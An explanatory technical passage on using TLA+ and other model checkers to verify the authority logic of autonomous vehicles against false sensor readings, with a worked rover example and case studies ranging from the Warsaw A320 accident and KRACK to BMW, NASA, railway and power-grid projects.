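To save memory, TLC stores a 64-bit number, called a fingerprint, for each state. If two states have the same fingerprint, TLC treats them as one and may leave part of the system unexplored. Lamport estimates the probability of such a collision as m(n − m)/2⁶⁴ for n generated states with m distinct fingerprints. This is about one in ten million for 1 million distinct states among 3 million generated. It rises to 11% for 1 billion among 3 billion, but few specifications of authority logic should need that many.

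A system's state combines the states of its parts, so the number of states grows quickly as parts are added. One rover has four reachable states. Ten rovers that take steps independently have 4¹⁰, or about a million, and twenty have about a trillion. If the rovers are interchangeable, TLC can treat states as the same when they differ only in which rover is which. Then only the number of rovers in each of the four states matters, which leaves 286 combinations for ten rovers. Lamport warns that this shortcut can make TLC miss violations of liveness properties.

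### What finite bounds leave out

TLC can finish only if the number of reachable states is finite, so engineers often have to limit it. Lamport's main example is a protocol for sending messages over an unreliable line, in which the message queues can grow without limit. He restricts each queue to two messages and uses two possible data values. His comments in the file that sets these limits are "Is this big enough?" and "Try 3 next."

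Limiting the starting distances that TLC checks can hide a fault. Suppose each move takes the rover two units closer instead of one. Starting from distance 3, it moves to 1, reads 1 and holds, so TLC finds no violation. Starting from 4, it moves to 2, reads 2, moves again and reaches 0, which is a violation. An engineer who checks only a start at 3 would miss this. Merz notes that a positive result applies only to the particular model that TLC checked, and that extending it to other cases takes engineering judgement.

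Limits can also make TLC pass a false liveness property. Lamport describes a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 2 forever, under a fairness condition that forbids it to stop. The counter never equals 1, so the property "the counter eventually equals 1" is false. To make TLC finish, the engineer has to cap the counter. Every behaviour TLC can then construct ends with the counter stuck at the cap, which violates the fairness condition. TLC ignores unfair behaviours, so it has none left to check and reports no error, as it would for any liveness property.

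### Symbolic checking and proof

A symbolic model checker represents many states with one formula instead of listing them. Apalache does this for TLA+ by turning the specification into constraints for a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy them. The engineer first has to add types to the specification, as Apalache's *Tutorial on the Snowcat Type Checker* explains. *SMT driven techniques for verifying distributed systems* (Kukovec, 2025) develops methods for such checkers, including one that reduces a potentially infinite number of transitions to a finite family of symbolic ones.

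For the rover, the engineer could use the solver to search for a whole number d, of any size, that is at least 1 before a step and below 1 after it. No such number exists for the correct module. For the rover that moves two units at a time, the solver returns d = 2, even if the specification starts at 3 and never reaches 2. Apalache can also check every behaviour up to a chosen number of steps, which limits the length of the behaviours instead of the values of d.

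TLAPS, the TLA+ proof system, checks proofs that a person writes, and a proof can cover every starting distance at once. Merz shows the usual pattern for an invariant:

1. Prove that the invariant holds in every initial state.
2. Prove that if it holds before a step, it holds after the step.
3. Conclude that it always holds.

Step 2 holds for Clearance because, with true readings, the rover moves only from a distance of at least 2. This argument does not depend on the rover starting at 3.

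Step 2 can fail even when the invariant is true. The rover that moves two units at a time from distance 3 never goes below 1, but a proof of Clearance fails at d = 2, which the invariant allows. The engineer has to strengthen the invariant to "d is odd and at least 1". The proof then succeeds, because a move from a distance of 3 or more leaves the distance odd and positive, and the rover holds at distance 1. The stronger invariant shows that the rover's safety depends on an odd starting distance, which TLC's "no error" report did not show and no sensible engineer would accept.

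Proof takes more effort than model checking. TLAPS could prove only safety properties when Merz wrote in 2019, and according to a post in the *tlaplus* users' group, its proof manager does not yet support proofs involving real numbers.

### Motion, time and probability

TLA+ can describe continuous quantities and real time, and Lamport's book covers both, but they are difficult to check. The TLC model checker can handle integers, strings, Booleans, and finite structures built from these, but not real numbers.

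An engineer can often replace continuous motion with a cautious assumption. A rover travelling at 1 metre per second that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 0.25 metres to stop. If the TLA+ module's unit of distance is longer than that, the module can assume that the rover stops within one unit. A tool such as KeYmaera X, which proves properties of systems whose motion follows differential equations, can then justify the assumption.

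Adding a clock to a specification multiplies the number of states. The software for the zoo turnstile had 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier. A clock that counts up to that deadline in steps of 10 milliseconds has 77 values, so the specification can have up to 77 times as many states. UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with real-valued clocks, handles ranges of times together instead of counting ticks.

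TLA+ has no way to express probabilities. A specification can allow a detector either to raise an alarm or not, and TLC will explore both possibilities, but it cannot include the fact that false alarms happen in 1% of cycles. PRISM and Storm use the probabilities of individual steps to compute the probability of reaching a bad state. For authority logic, ignoring probability is often an advantage, because an adversary does not choose readings at random and a safe rule must handle every possible reading.

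### Reading a claim of "N states, no violation"

Burak Oktenli, of Georgetown University, has designed HMAA, an architecture that reduces a vehicle's authority as trust in its sensors declines. His report *HMAA*, deposited on 4 March 2026, supports its safety claims with random simulations and ten tests at boundary values, and lists formal proof and hardware tests as future work. In a later abstract addressed to the US defence research agency DARPA, *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, he claims that TLC has checked a TLA+ specification of HMAA, and gives a state count. The abstract circulates on a third-party site, so the count needs to be confirmed from Oktenli's own files before anyone relies on it. Oktenli is the sole author of both documents, and neither has been peer reviewed.

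Even a confirmed number would mean little without details of the run. N could be the number of states generated or only the distinct ones. TLC also has a simulation mode, which follows random behaviours until someone stops it and does not guarantee that it covers them all. An exhaustive search ends with no states left in the queue, so a published claim should include the line of output that shows this.

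HMAA computes an authority value between 0 and 1 from four inputs: operator quality, confidence in the context, environmental threat, and sensor trust (τ). TLC cannot compute with such fractions, so the specification has to represent them as whole numbers. Rounding each input to the nearest tenth gives it 11 possible values, so the four inputs have 11⁴ = 14,641 combinations. A count in the tens of thousands can therefore come from rounding alone and does not show that the model is detailed.

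Coarser rounding of trust, τ, could keep TLC from testing the rule that stops a rover's authority from switching back and forth. In Oktenli's *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed*, a rover loses authority when τ falls below 0.6 and regains it only when τ rises above 0.8. If a specification allows only the values 0, 0.5 and 1 for τ, TLC never tests the range between the two thresholds, where authority is supposed to stay the same. The published designs also differ. The March report has five authority tiers, while the testbed has four levels, from A3 (full autonomy) to A0 (motors disabled), so readers need to know which design TLC checked to interpret a claim about "HMAA".

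A claim of "no violation" covers only the properties that someone wrote down, so the list of properties matters as much as the count. The testbed's rules prevent more than two changes of level in any ten seconds, and the published description leaves open whether this applies to reductions. Suppose it does, and that authority falls one level at a time. If trust collapses, the rover drops from A3 to A2 and then to A1, and has to wait up to ten seconds before it can drop to A0 and disable its motors. This behavior would satisfy a property that limits the number of changes but violate one that requires A0 soon after trust becomes critically low, and TLC would print the sequence of events that led to the violation.

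In HMAA, sensor trust (τ) is an input rather than something the specification proves, which is the most important detail for deception. The authority value is the product of τ and three other factors. If those three multiply to 0.9, a trust of 0.3 gives an authority of 0.27, and a trust of 0.9 gives 0.81. TLC or a proof could establish that low trust always leads to low authority, but not that trust is low when the readings are false, because a separate component computes τ, mainly from how well the sensors agree. If an adversary makes every sensor report the same false position, there is no disagreement to lower τ.

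Oktenli's *ADARA* (2026), a prototype that uses only synthetic sensor data, reduces the authority value for suspected deception by multiplying it by 1 − λP, where P is the estimated probability of deception and λ sets the strength of the correction. With λ = 0.5 and P = 0.8, an authority of 0.81 falls to 0.49. An undetectable attack produces the same P as an honest history, so the vehicle keeps the authority it would have had without the attack.

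## Adding false readings and environment assumptions to the specification

To add an adversary to the rover module, an engineer can replace the line r' = d, which makes every reading true, with one that makes TLC try every possible reading at every step:

```
Next == /\ r' \in 0..3
        /\ a' = IF r' >= 2 THEN "MOVE" ELSE "HOLD"
        /\ d' = IF a' = "MOVE" /\ d > 0 THEN d - 1 ELSE d
```

\in means "is a member of", and 0..3 is the set of whole numbers from 0 to 3. The condition d > 0 keeps the distance from going below 0, since a rover that has hit the obstacle can't get any closer. The authority logic, on the line for a', is unchanged.

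### What the rover believes and what is true

If TLC checks only MoveRule (the rover moves only on a reading of at least 2), it now finds 15 reachable states instead of 4:

| True distance | Reading and action | States |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 HOLD (the start), 0 HOLD, 1 HOLD | 3 |
| 2 | 0 HOLD, 1 HOLD, 2 MOVE, 3 MOVE | 4 |
| 1 | the same four | 4 |
| 0 | the same four | 4 |

MoveRule holds in all 15. Clearance, which requires a distance of at least 1, fails after three steps. For example, if the sensor reads 3 every time, the rover moves from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0.

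MoveRule can hold when Clearance fails because MoveRule is about r and a, which the rover stores, while Clearance is about d, which the rover can't access. The original module linked r to d by setting r' = d. Without that link, MoveRule still holds but implies nothing about d.

A reader can check what a verification claim covers by listing the variables in each invariant. If the controller stores all of them, the invariant is about the controller's beliefs. "The vehicle never moves when an obstacle is near" could be about the world or about the controller's beliefs, depending on whether "near" refers to the obstacle's actual position or to the controller's estimate of it.

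### Checking each reading against the last

The rover could guard against false readings by predicting each reading from its last reading and last action, and holding for one cycle whenever the new reading doesn't match. TLC still finds a collision in four steps, even when the rover starts at distance 3 with a correct reading. The sensor correctly reads 3 and then 2, and the rover moves to distance 1. The adversary then supplies a false 2, and the rover holds because the predicted reading was 1. After a hold, the predicted reading is the same as the last one, so when the adversary supplies 2 again, it matches and the rover moves into the obstacle.

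The flaw is that the rover treats a reading it has just rejected as a basis for its next prediction. A fourth variable, ok, fixes this by remembering whether any reading has ever failed the check:

```
Expected == IF a = "MOVE" THEN r - 1 ELSE r

Next == /\ r' \in 0..3
        /\ ok' = (ok /\ r' = Expected)
        /\ a' = IF ok' /\ r' >= 2 THEN "MOVE" ELSE "HOLD"
        /\ d' = IF a' = "MOVE" /\ d > 0 THEN d - 1 ELSE d
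```

With ok true at the start and d = r = 3, TLC finds 16 states, and Clearance holds in all of them. In four of these states ok is still true, and they are the four states of the original honest module. In the other 12 the rover has stopped for good. (That is a harsh response to what may have been a slipping wheel.)

Now let the rover start at a true distance of 2 or 3, while the first reading is still 3. Clearance fails in two steps:

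| State | True distance | Reading | Action | ok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | HOLD | TRUE |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | MOVE | TRUE |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | MOVE | TRUE |

Each reading is one more than the actual distance when the sensor took it, so the check never fails. The pair of indistinguishable histories found earlier by hand has the same offset.

The check is still worth having because proving Clearance then requires only that the first reading is true and that each move covers exactly one unit, rather than that every reading is true. An operator could confirm the first reading with a tape measure, but nobody could do that for every reading a working rover takes.

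### Separating the machine from the world

In the rover module, one formula covers the sensor, the logic and the wheels. Wayne instead writes two formulas, Machine for the controller's steps and World for everything outside its control. Next allows a step of either kind.

Wayne's example is a controller that nudges a number into a target range. The number can't stay there if the world never stops interfering, so he looked for a weaker guarantee. He had TLC check that if the world acts only a finite number of times, the number eventually enters the range and stays there. TLC reported no violation. In 2019 Markus Kuppe, the head developer of TLC, pointed out that TLC would also have accepted the same claim with "the number eventually enters the range and stays there" replaced by FALSE.

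The definition of World caused the problem. A World step can set the number to anything from 0 to 10, so every Machine step, such as the controller changing 7 to 6, also counted as a World step. A fairness condition made the controller act forever, so no behaviour could satisfy the premise that World steps happen only finitely often. An implication with an impossible premise is true whatever its conclusion, so the property held vacuously. The correct premise is that steps allowed by World but not by Machine happen only finitely often. The property still holds with this premise, now for the intended reason.

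It is easy to make the same mistake with the rover. Suppose an engineer keeps r' \in 0..3 in the first module and puts the assumption of true readings into the property instead:

[](r = d) => []Clearance

TLC reports no violation, but the assumption rules out the runs it was supposed to describe, because r is one more than d after an honest move. If Spec also includes the fairness condition WF_vars(Next), no behaviour satisfies the assumption. The engineer should have compared the new reading with the old distance, r' = d. Wayne notes that TLC can't check an implication whose premise is a plain "always" condition on steps, so in practice this assumption belongs inside Next.

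Kuppe's observation suggests an easy test for any property of the form "if the environment assumptions hold, then the system is safe". The test is to replace the conclusion with FALSE and run TLC again. If TLC still finds no violation, the assumptions can never hold in the model, so the original result is no evidence that the system is safe.

Wayne argues elsewhere that a condition the world can break isn't an invariant, and that engineers should aim for resilience instead, meaning that the system restores the condition after losing it. Resilience suits a thermostat or a server pool, but it doesn't help with Clearance, because a rover can't undo a collision. The engineer therefore has to find out which assumptions keep d at 1 or more.

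### Finding assumptions from counterexamples

One way to find the assumptions is to start with none and let the environment do anything. The engineer runs the model checker and reads the counterexample. If it includes something that won't happen in the real environment, the engineer adds an assumption that excludes it, and repeats the process until the property holds. Dinh and Holvoet used this procedure on an inspection drone in *Verifying autonomous decision making against environment assumptions*.

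A counterexample doesn't always mean that the specification needs another assumption. *Formal Verification of an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of error that can make a check fail: the property may not express what its author meant, the model may not match the design, or the design may be wrong. The rover that trusted a repeated false reading had a faulty design. If an engineer had added the assumption that the sensor never repeats a false reading, TLC would have found no violation, but the design would still have been faulty.

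For the rover without the check, the obvious assumption is r' = d. It is much stronger than necessary. In every counterexample, the final step is a move from distance 1, so it is enough to assume this:

d = 1 => r' <= 1

With this line added to Next, readings at distances 2 and 3 can still be anything. TLC finds 11 states, and Clearance holds in all of them. The weaker assumption is also more useful because it identifies what to test. The engineer can park the rover one unit from an obstacle and look for readings of 2 or more. An adversary can use the same assumption to work out when to attack.

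The other assumptions in W deserve the same treatment. Relaxing them one at a time in the original module gives these results:

| What the model now allows | MoveRule | Clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Any reading from 0 to 3 | holds | fails in 3 steps |
| A move that covers 0 or 1 units | holds | holds |
| A move that covers 1 or 2 units | holds | fails in 2 steps |
| An obstacle that can roll closer | holds | fails in 3 steps |

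Slipping wheels are harmless as long as readings are true, so the proof didn't need to exclude them. MoveRule holds in every row, which is another sign that it doesn't depend on the world.

This procedure is dangerous because an engineer can make any counterexample disappear by assuming enough. Assuming r' = d, for example, rules out the attack that was the reason for changing the module. Dinh and Holvoet list as an example assumption that the drone never loses its communication link, and their whole analysis assumes that the state variables are monitored correctly. Because they state this openly, a reader can see that the result doesn't cover jamming or false sensor data. I'd be more worried about a verification report with no such list, since its assumptions are probably still there, somewhere in the definition of Next.

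Some fields set the limit on simultaneous failures in advance. Buzhinsky et al. (2019) checked the protection logic of a nuclear reactor with hardware failures included in the model, but only one at a time, as Finnish regulatory guides require. A limit of one failure is sensible when components break independently, but it needs a separate justification when an adversary could cause the failures.

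### How far the world may deviate

A program can compute how wrong the environment assumptions may be before a safety property fails, which avoids guessing the assumptions one by one. In *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023) model the environment as a set of states with permitted transitions between them, and a deviation as a set of extra transitions. They define a system's robustness as the set of all the largest deviations under which the safety property still holds.

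The rover example is small enough to work this out by hand. At each distance from 1 to 3, the sensor can give three false readings, for nine in total. With the guard r ≥ 2, seven of the nine can happen in any combination without a collision. The exceptions are readings of 2 and 3 at distance 1.

Now change the guard to r ≥ 3. An honest rover stops at distance 2, one unit earlier than before. In exchange, it can tolerate eight of the nine falsifications, in either of two ways:

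- The sensor may do anything except read 3 at distance 1.
- The sensor may do anything except read 3 at distance 2, in which case the rover never gets as close as 1.

The definition needs a collection of deviations instead of a single one because each of these two is harmless alone, but a sensor that can give both false readings will cause a collision. The second, stricter guard is also strictly more robust than the first in the sense of Meira-Góes and colleagues, because every deviation the first tolerates is included in one that the second tolerates.

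The researchers make the same kind of comparison between two radiation therapy machines. The Therac-25 gave patients overdoses, several of them fatal. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks that kept the X-ray beam off until a part called the flattener was in position. The researchers modelled a nurse who types "x" for X-ray or "e" for electron mode, presses enter, waits for "beam ready", and presses "b" to fire. The machine must never fire an X-ray without the flattener in place. Both machines meet this requirement, so ordinary model checking can't distinguish them.

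The robustness calculation shows that the Therac-20 also tolerates a nurse who types "e", moves back up with the arrow key and changes the mode to "x". On the Therac-25, a nurse who does this and fires quickly can start the X-ray before the flattener has rotated into place. The researchers then changed the model of the Therac-25's terminal so that it ignores all keys between "beam ready" and the end of the rotation. This made it exactly as robust as the Therac-20 without new hardware.

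In another of their cases, which includes an adversary, a voter is supposed to confirm a choice before leaving the booth. If the voter forgets, a corrupt official can enter, press "back" and change the vote, as happened in a real election fraud in the United States. The voter's honest mistake breaks the assumption, and the official only exploits it.

Computing these envelopes by trying every combination of nine falsifications takes 512 model-checking runs, and the number doubles with each additional transition. Meira-Góes and colleagues use a faster method, which starts with every transition allowed and searches for sets of transitions whose removal keeps the system safe. It still takes exponential time in the worst case.

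A more serious limitation for deception is that deviations can only add transitions between the model's existing states, using its existing actions. If an engineer models the rover with a single variable for both the distance and the reading, no deviation can make them differ. The engineer therefore has to think of the false reading and model it separately before a program can calculate how much of it the rover can tolerate.

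### Three systems whose assumptions failed

Daniel Jackson's simplified account of the 1993 Warsaw landing has a single signal from the wheels. The *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes the actual rules. The thrust reversers would deploy only when the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The ground spoilers, panels on the wings that help an aircraft brake, would extend under the same condition or when the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The crew could not override either rule.

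The pilots banked the aircraft to counter a crosswind, so the right gear touched down first, 770 metres along the runway. The left gear followed 9 seconds and 755 metres later. The logic kept the spoilers and reversers locked until then because it required both shock absorbers to be compressed. It worked as its designers had specified, but the specification depended on the false assumption that an aircraft that needs to brake has its weight on both gears. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots. At its average rate of braking, it would have needed about another 310 metres to stop.

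The Commission gives the crew's decisions, not the logic, as the main cause, because they continued the landing with too much tailwind and speed when they could still have gone around. It also says the design affected their actions, and recommends that the manufacturer look into an emergency override. The accident is evidence about a false assumption rather than about a proof, since the Commission doesn't mention formal verification.

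On the Boeing 737 MAX, a flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor showed too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. False readings from a single sensor activated MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. No adversary was involved. Disagreement between the two sensors would have been a reason to withhold authority over the nose from MCAS.

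The Wi-Fi case did involve a proof. When a device joins a network protected by WPA2, the standard security protocol, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005, researchers proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and lets each side confirm the other's identity. Vanhoef's *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017) describes an attack that leaves both properties intact.

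The attack works as follows:

1. The device receives message 3, sends message 4, and installs the key. It numbers the packets it encrypts, starting from the beginning.
2. An attacker positioned between the two sides blocks message 4. The access point assumes that message 3 got lost and sends it again.
3. The device accepts the second copy and installs the same key again, which resets the packet numbers.
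4. The device now encrypts new packets with numbers it has already used.

The encryption is secure only if no number repeats under the same key. If one does, the attacker can decrypt and replay packets, and with some encryption protocols can also forge them. The attacker never learns the key, so the theorem about the handshake is still true. As Vanhoef explains, the proof didn't model when a device should install the key.

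The encryption protocol had its own security proof, as Vanhoef points out in his slides on the attack. In the terms used for the rover, the assumption that packet numbers were unique was part of the encryption's W, and the handshake was part of its environment. Nobody had proved that the handshake would keep that assumption true. *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, by the formal methods company Galois, presents this as a warning that a protocol's specification may be too imprecise to guarantee security.

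Following the standard more closely didn't help either. Devices that accepted repeated copies of message 3, as the standard requires, were vulnerable to the attack on the four-message handshake. Windows and iOS violated the standard by rejecting the copies, which protected them from this attack, though they were still vulnerable to a related attack on group keys.

*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, published in 2020, gives the first model detailed enough to reveal these attacks. The model includes the handshake, the encryption and the interactions between them, and it lets an attacker exploit repeated packet numbers. The attacks appear in the model when the countermeasures are left out, and the researchers used it to prove that the patched protocol meets its security claims.

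## How safety engineers have used model checking

Engineers have used model checkers on the rules that control drones, cars, aircraft, rovers, railways and power grids. Most of the projects described here used tools other than TLA+. Several of their models exclude false inputs by assuming that a failed part sends nothing or that a monitor always detects the fault.

### From hazards to invariants

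Safety engineers have long had other ways to look for dangerous failures. A hazard analysis lists the harmful events a system could cause. A fault tree starts from one of those events and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the other direction, using a table to list how each component can fail and what would follow.

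Engineers draw much of a specification from these analyses. For the rover, the hazard of hitting the obstacle becomes the invariant Clearance. An FMEA entry such as "range sensor reads too high" becomes a step that the environment may take. The model checker then tries the failures at every moment and in every order. Listing all those combinations in a table would take far too many rows.

*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter et al., 2020) describes the model checking of a BMW system that was already in road tests. The driver doesn't have to watch the road, so the car has to keep driving for a while after a failure. The system has two channels, each able to drive the car, and it has one normal operating mode and three fallback modes. Seven connected state machines decide which mode is active. BMW calls this the arbitration logic, and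 it is authority logic in the sense used here.

A hazard analysis had already produced six safety goals. One requires the logic to activate a working fallback within 200 milliseconds of a failure. The engineers turned the goals into temporal formulas and checked them with NuSMV, a symbolic model checker. The checks covered 48 single failures and 2,256 ordered pairs. Order matters because the right fallback can depend on which failure came first, and an ordinary fault tree doesn't record that. Schmid and colleagues argue that FMEA can handle the failures and the states the system settles into, but not the sequences in between, which may number in the billions.

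NuSMV found one fault, in which two operating modes could become active at once if a communication bus recovered at a particular moment. The researchers call this failure theoretical, but it seems unlikely that anyone would have found it by filling in a table.

Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner (2020) describe the computing side of the same project in *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking*, with slightly different counts. Their model had about 1,500 lines and 42 failure states. Checking those states alone and in pairs took 1,806 runs. An exhaustive search took too much time or memory, so they limited each run to 70 steps. The runs then took about 30 hours in total on 40 processor cores. Each step stands for 10 milliseconds, so a run covers 0.7 seconds of driving, including 0.15 seconds of start-up. They argue that this is long enough for the system to switch modes and settle, but concede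 that a longer run might contain a violation. Their model also updates every control unit at the same instant, so it could miss faults that depend on which unit acts first.

Schmid and colleagues assume that the car's communication protection catches every corrupted message, so they model a communication failure as silence. This matters for deception because the model omits the case where a control unit sends a valid but false "ready" signal.

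### One drone and five model checkers

Dinh and Holvoet verified the decision rules of a drone that inspects electricity pylons. The rules had already run on a real aircraft, a DJI Matrice 100. The rules use 16 state variables, such as whether the drone is flying, whether its battery is low and whether something is blocking its path. The variables have 221,184 possible combinations of values, and the rules select one of 17 actions for each combination. Dinh and Holvoet used a standard algorithm for simplifying truth tables to reduce the table of combinations and actions to one logical formula per action.

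The drone had to satisfy four properties:

1. It always lands in one of the predefined landing zones.
2. It never flies without permission.
3. It always notifies the operator when its battery is low, something blocks it, its communication link degrades or its obstacle detector fails.
4. In normal circumstances it eventually completes the inspection.

These properties hold only under certain assumptions. The drone can't notify anyone over a dead communication link, so one assumption is that the link never fails completely. Others are that the drone starts in a landing zone, moves only while flying, and eventually lands if it keeps trying. The fourth property also requires the operator to give permission at some point.

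Dinh and Holvoet tried five model checkers, allowing each 20 minutes per property. They began with a simplified set of rules with six variables and 64 combinations. This set left out the variables for permission, so only three properties applied.

| Model checker | Simplified rules, 3 properties | Full rules, 4 properties |
|---|---|---|
| ProB | verified all, in 1.6 to 31 seconds | verified none |
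| SPIN | verified one, in 0.5 seconds | verified none |
| TLC | verified all, in 1.1 to 1.4 seconds | verified none |
| Alloy | verified all, in 0.4 to 0.6 seconds | verified all, in 1.0 to 4.0 seconds |
| NuSMV | verified all, in about 0.01 seconds | verified all, in 0.02 to 0.6 seconds |

On the full rules, TLC and ProB couldn't even find a counterexample when the necessary assumptions were missing. SPIN found one for the first property after 2 minutes 43 seconds. Alloy searched only sequences of up to 50 steps, so its results are weaker than a complete verification.

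Dinh and Holvoet attribute the failures to the fact that ProB, SPIN and TLC handle states one at a time. A rough calculation supports this. Without assumptions, every variable can take any value at every step, so any of the 221,184 combinations can follow any other. That gives about 49 billion possible steps, so TLC would have had to generate about 40 million states per second to finish in 20 minutes. The simplified rules have only 64 × 64 = 4,096 possible steps.

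The result is about TLC rather than TLA+. *Specification and Verification with the TLA+ Trifecta* (2022) also covers Apalache, which Dinh and Holvoet didn't test. They found TLA+ expressive enough for all their properties and assumptions, though they had to understand the language well to know where in the specification each assumption belonged. They don't claim their models were the best possible, and they warn against generalising from one drone.

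All four results also depend on correct monitoring of the state variables. In an example from Dinh and Holvoet, a drone lands if its battery is low and otherwise continues towards its destination. If the variable indicates that the battery is fine when it is nearly empty, the drone flies on, as the rules require. They point out that rules can allow for doubt by giving a variable a third value, "unknown". This helps when the perception software detects that it has lost track of something, but an undetectable attack would supply a definite value that is wrong.

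### Assuming that every fault is detected

In *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020), Fu, Groote and colleagues designed another driving system with a fallback channel. Depending on which parts have failed, the car can drive to a repair shop, pull over gently, pull over quickly or brake to a halt without using its sensors. The researchers modelled the design in mCRL2, a language and toolset for communicating processes, and checked five requirements. One was that exactly one component controls the car at any time and that this component is not faulty.

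The researchers had to limit how many messages the network in the model could hold. With a limit of one or two messages, an early version of the design met every requirement. With a limit of three, the model had 215 million states, and after more than ten days the tool found a deadlock. The safety controller had filled the network with reports of a faulty sensor and then failed. The main controller detected the failure and tried to send the command to drive to a repair shop, but the network had no room for it. The researchers fixed the design by letting the main controller read waiting reports whenever it could not send.

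Lamport wrote "Try 3 next" beside a similar limit, which would have been good advice here. With a limit of three, the final model already had more than a billion states and took several days to check on a powerful server, and nobody knows what a limit of four would have shown.

Two of the assumptions Fu and colleagues list matter a lot. First, the model allows only combinations of faults that leave some fallback available. The verification therefore shows that the logic uses a working fallback when there is one, but not how often there is one. Second, the model assumes that all faults are permanent and always detected. The design relies on monitors to detect them. It can catch a falsely detected object, for instance, by comparing different kinds of sensor or by comparing the main channel with the safety channel. An adversary who makes both channels report the same false object would defeat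 the comparison between channels, and the verified logic would not respond.

### NASA's aircraft and rovers

A model checker can also explain a fault that engineers have already noticed. ICAROUS is NASA's prototype software for unmanned aircraft. One of its modules gives control to a single handler at a time, such as the one for takeoff, the flight plan or landing, according to a set of triggers and priorities. The flight-plan handler didn't start by itself after takeoff, so the developers had added code to start it manually. Humphrey and Muñoz, in *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, modelled this part of ICAROUS in Spin and found three problems, each of which appeared after they had fixed the one before:

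1. The handler was waiting for the mission status to become "flight", but nothing ever set it to that value.
2. Once it could start, the handler kept finishing and restarting, and sent the flight plan again each time.
3. When the landing handler took over, the flight-plan handler never ran its shutdown step.

The model contains no sensor values, and the aircraft reaches each waypoint after an arbitrary number of steps. The results therefore cover the order in which handlers get control, but not whether the aircraft's position estimate is correct. When the developers made the same changes in an experimental version of the code, it passed 43 of 44 tests. The remaining test involved the module that monitors other aircraft, and the model had left that module out.

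Spin has a longer record in space software. Humphrey and Muñoz cite its use to find and correct design errors for NASA's Deep Space 1 and Mars Science Laboratory missions. The 2023 survey *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* also notes its use on safety-critical software.

A failed check doesn't always lead engineers to change the design. *Design, Formalization, and Verification of Decision Making for Intelligent Systems* describes work by Hejase, Katis and Mavridou on NASA's Troupe project, in which 4 to 10 rovers map an area together. They wrote 196 requirements in FRET, a NASA tool that translates structured English into logic. Another NASA tool, CoCoSim, attached the requirements to a model of the rovers' decision logic, and the model checker Kind 2 tested whether the model met them. The whole analysis took 48 minutes. All 95 requirements about moving from one state to another failed,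 and the other 101 held.

One of the 95 requirements was that a rover that has finished collecting data in part of its zone must transmit the data next. In the counterexample, the rover finished its whole zone at the same moment and started relaying data for other rovers instead, because that transition had a higher priority. Hejase and colleagues decided that the requirements were wrong and added the condition that no higher-priority event is active. All 95 then held.

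This decision may have been right, but the paper doesn't justify it well enough. The rovers' written procedure is to start relaying only after mapping the zone and transmitting the data, so the counterexample might have revealed a missing condition in the design. The corrected requirements also take their conditions from the model they are supposed to test, so like the rover's MoveRule, they are better for catching slips than for catching a mistaken priority.

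### Railways and power grids

On a railway, the authority logic is the interlocking, which controls a station's signals and points so that trains never get conflicting routes. Its rules are mostly yes-or-no conditions, which suit model checking. *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (2015) generates a NuSMV model automatically from a station's data and takes the safety properties from the track layout and the signalling rules. This approach checks one interlocking at a time. *Towards the verification of a generic interlocking logic* (2024), from a project by RFI, the company that manages Italy's rail network, works towards verifying general rules instead. It combines Dafny, a language for writing programs with proofs, with a form of model checking that handles systems of any size. Its case study is artificial but meant to be representative.

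*Improving system resilience through formal verification of transactive energy controls* (Ransil, Hammersley and O'Sullivan) uses TLA+ to model an electricity market on a feeder, the local network that carries electricity to customers, after an outage cuts it off from the main grid. Customers with their own generators can then sell power to their neighbours. A controller announces a price, adds up how much each customer would use or supply at that price, and adjusts the price until supply and demand balance to within 50 kilowatts.

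The invariant required the two to balance whenever the search for a price ended. The check reached 1,573,167 distinct states and found no violation. The researchers then let some customers' answers arrive only every second round, so the controller sometimes used old answers. Since a search that never ends can't violate the first invariant, they added a second that forbids the search from repeating itself. The second invariant failed when two customers were slow. The price went from 45 cents to 44, 42, 43 and back to 45, and would have repeated this cycle forever. Both customers changed their demand sharply at prices in this range, by more than the 50 kilowatts the controller could tolerate.

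Each answer was true when the customer sent it, and nobody falsified anything afterward, but the controller's total no longer matched the state of the feeder. An adversary who could only delay messages might therefore be able to keep the market from settling.

A TLA+ specification can also include sensor error. *Formal Verification of Digital Twins with TLA and Information Leakage Control* (Huang, Varshney and Willcox, 2024) specifies a digital twin, a computer model that tracks a drone's structural health from sensors on its wings and sends the drone commands. Health is a whole number from 0 to 100, and each reading may be correct or off by 1 in either direction. Messages can arrive out of order. The specification allows any sequence of errors, including one in which every reading is 1 too high. A safety property that holds in this model would therefore hold against an adversary who could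 shift readings by at most 1, whether or not anyone could detect the attack.

### How much the case reports prove

Most of these accounts come from people who developed or chose the methods they describe, and projects that gave up on model checking are probably less likely to publish. The accounts are good evidence that model checking can find faults in systems of realistic size, but they provide little evidence about whether it finds more than other methods would for the same effort. Schmid and colleagues claim that they detected failures that other analyses would have overlooked. That is plausible for the fault with two active modes, but they didn't have a separate team look for it by testing or FMEA. They also report that writing the formal requirements took significant time, but don't say how much.

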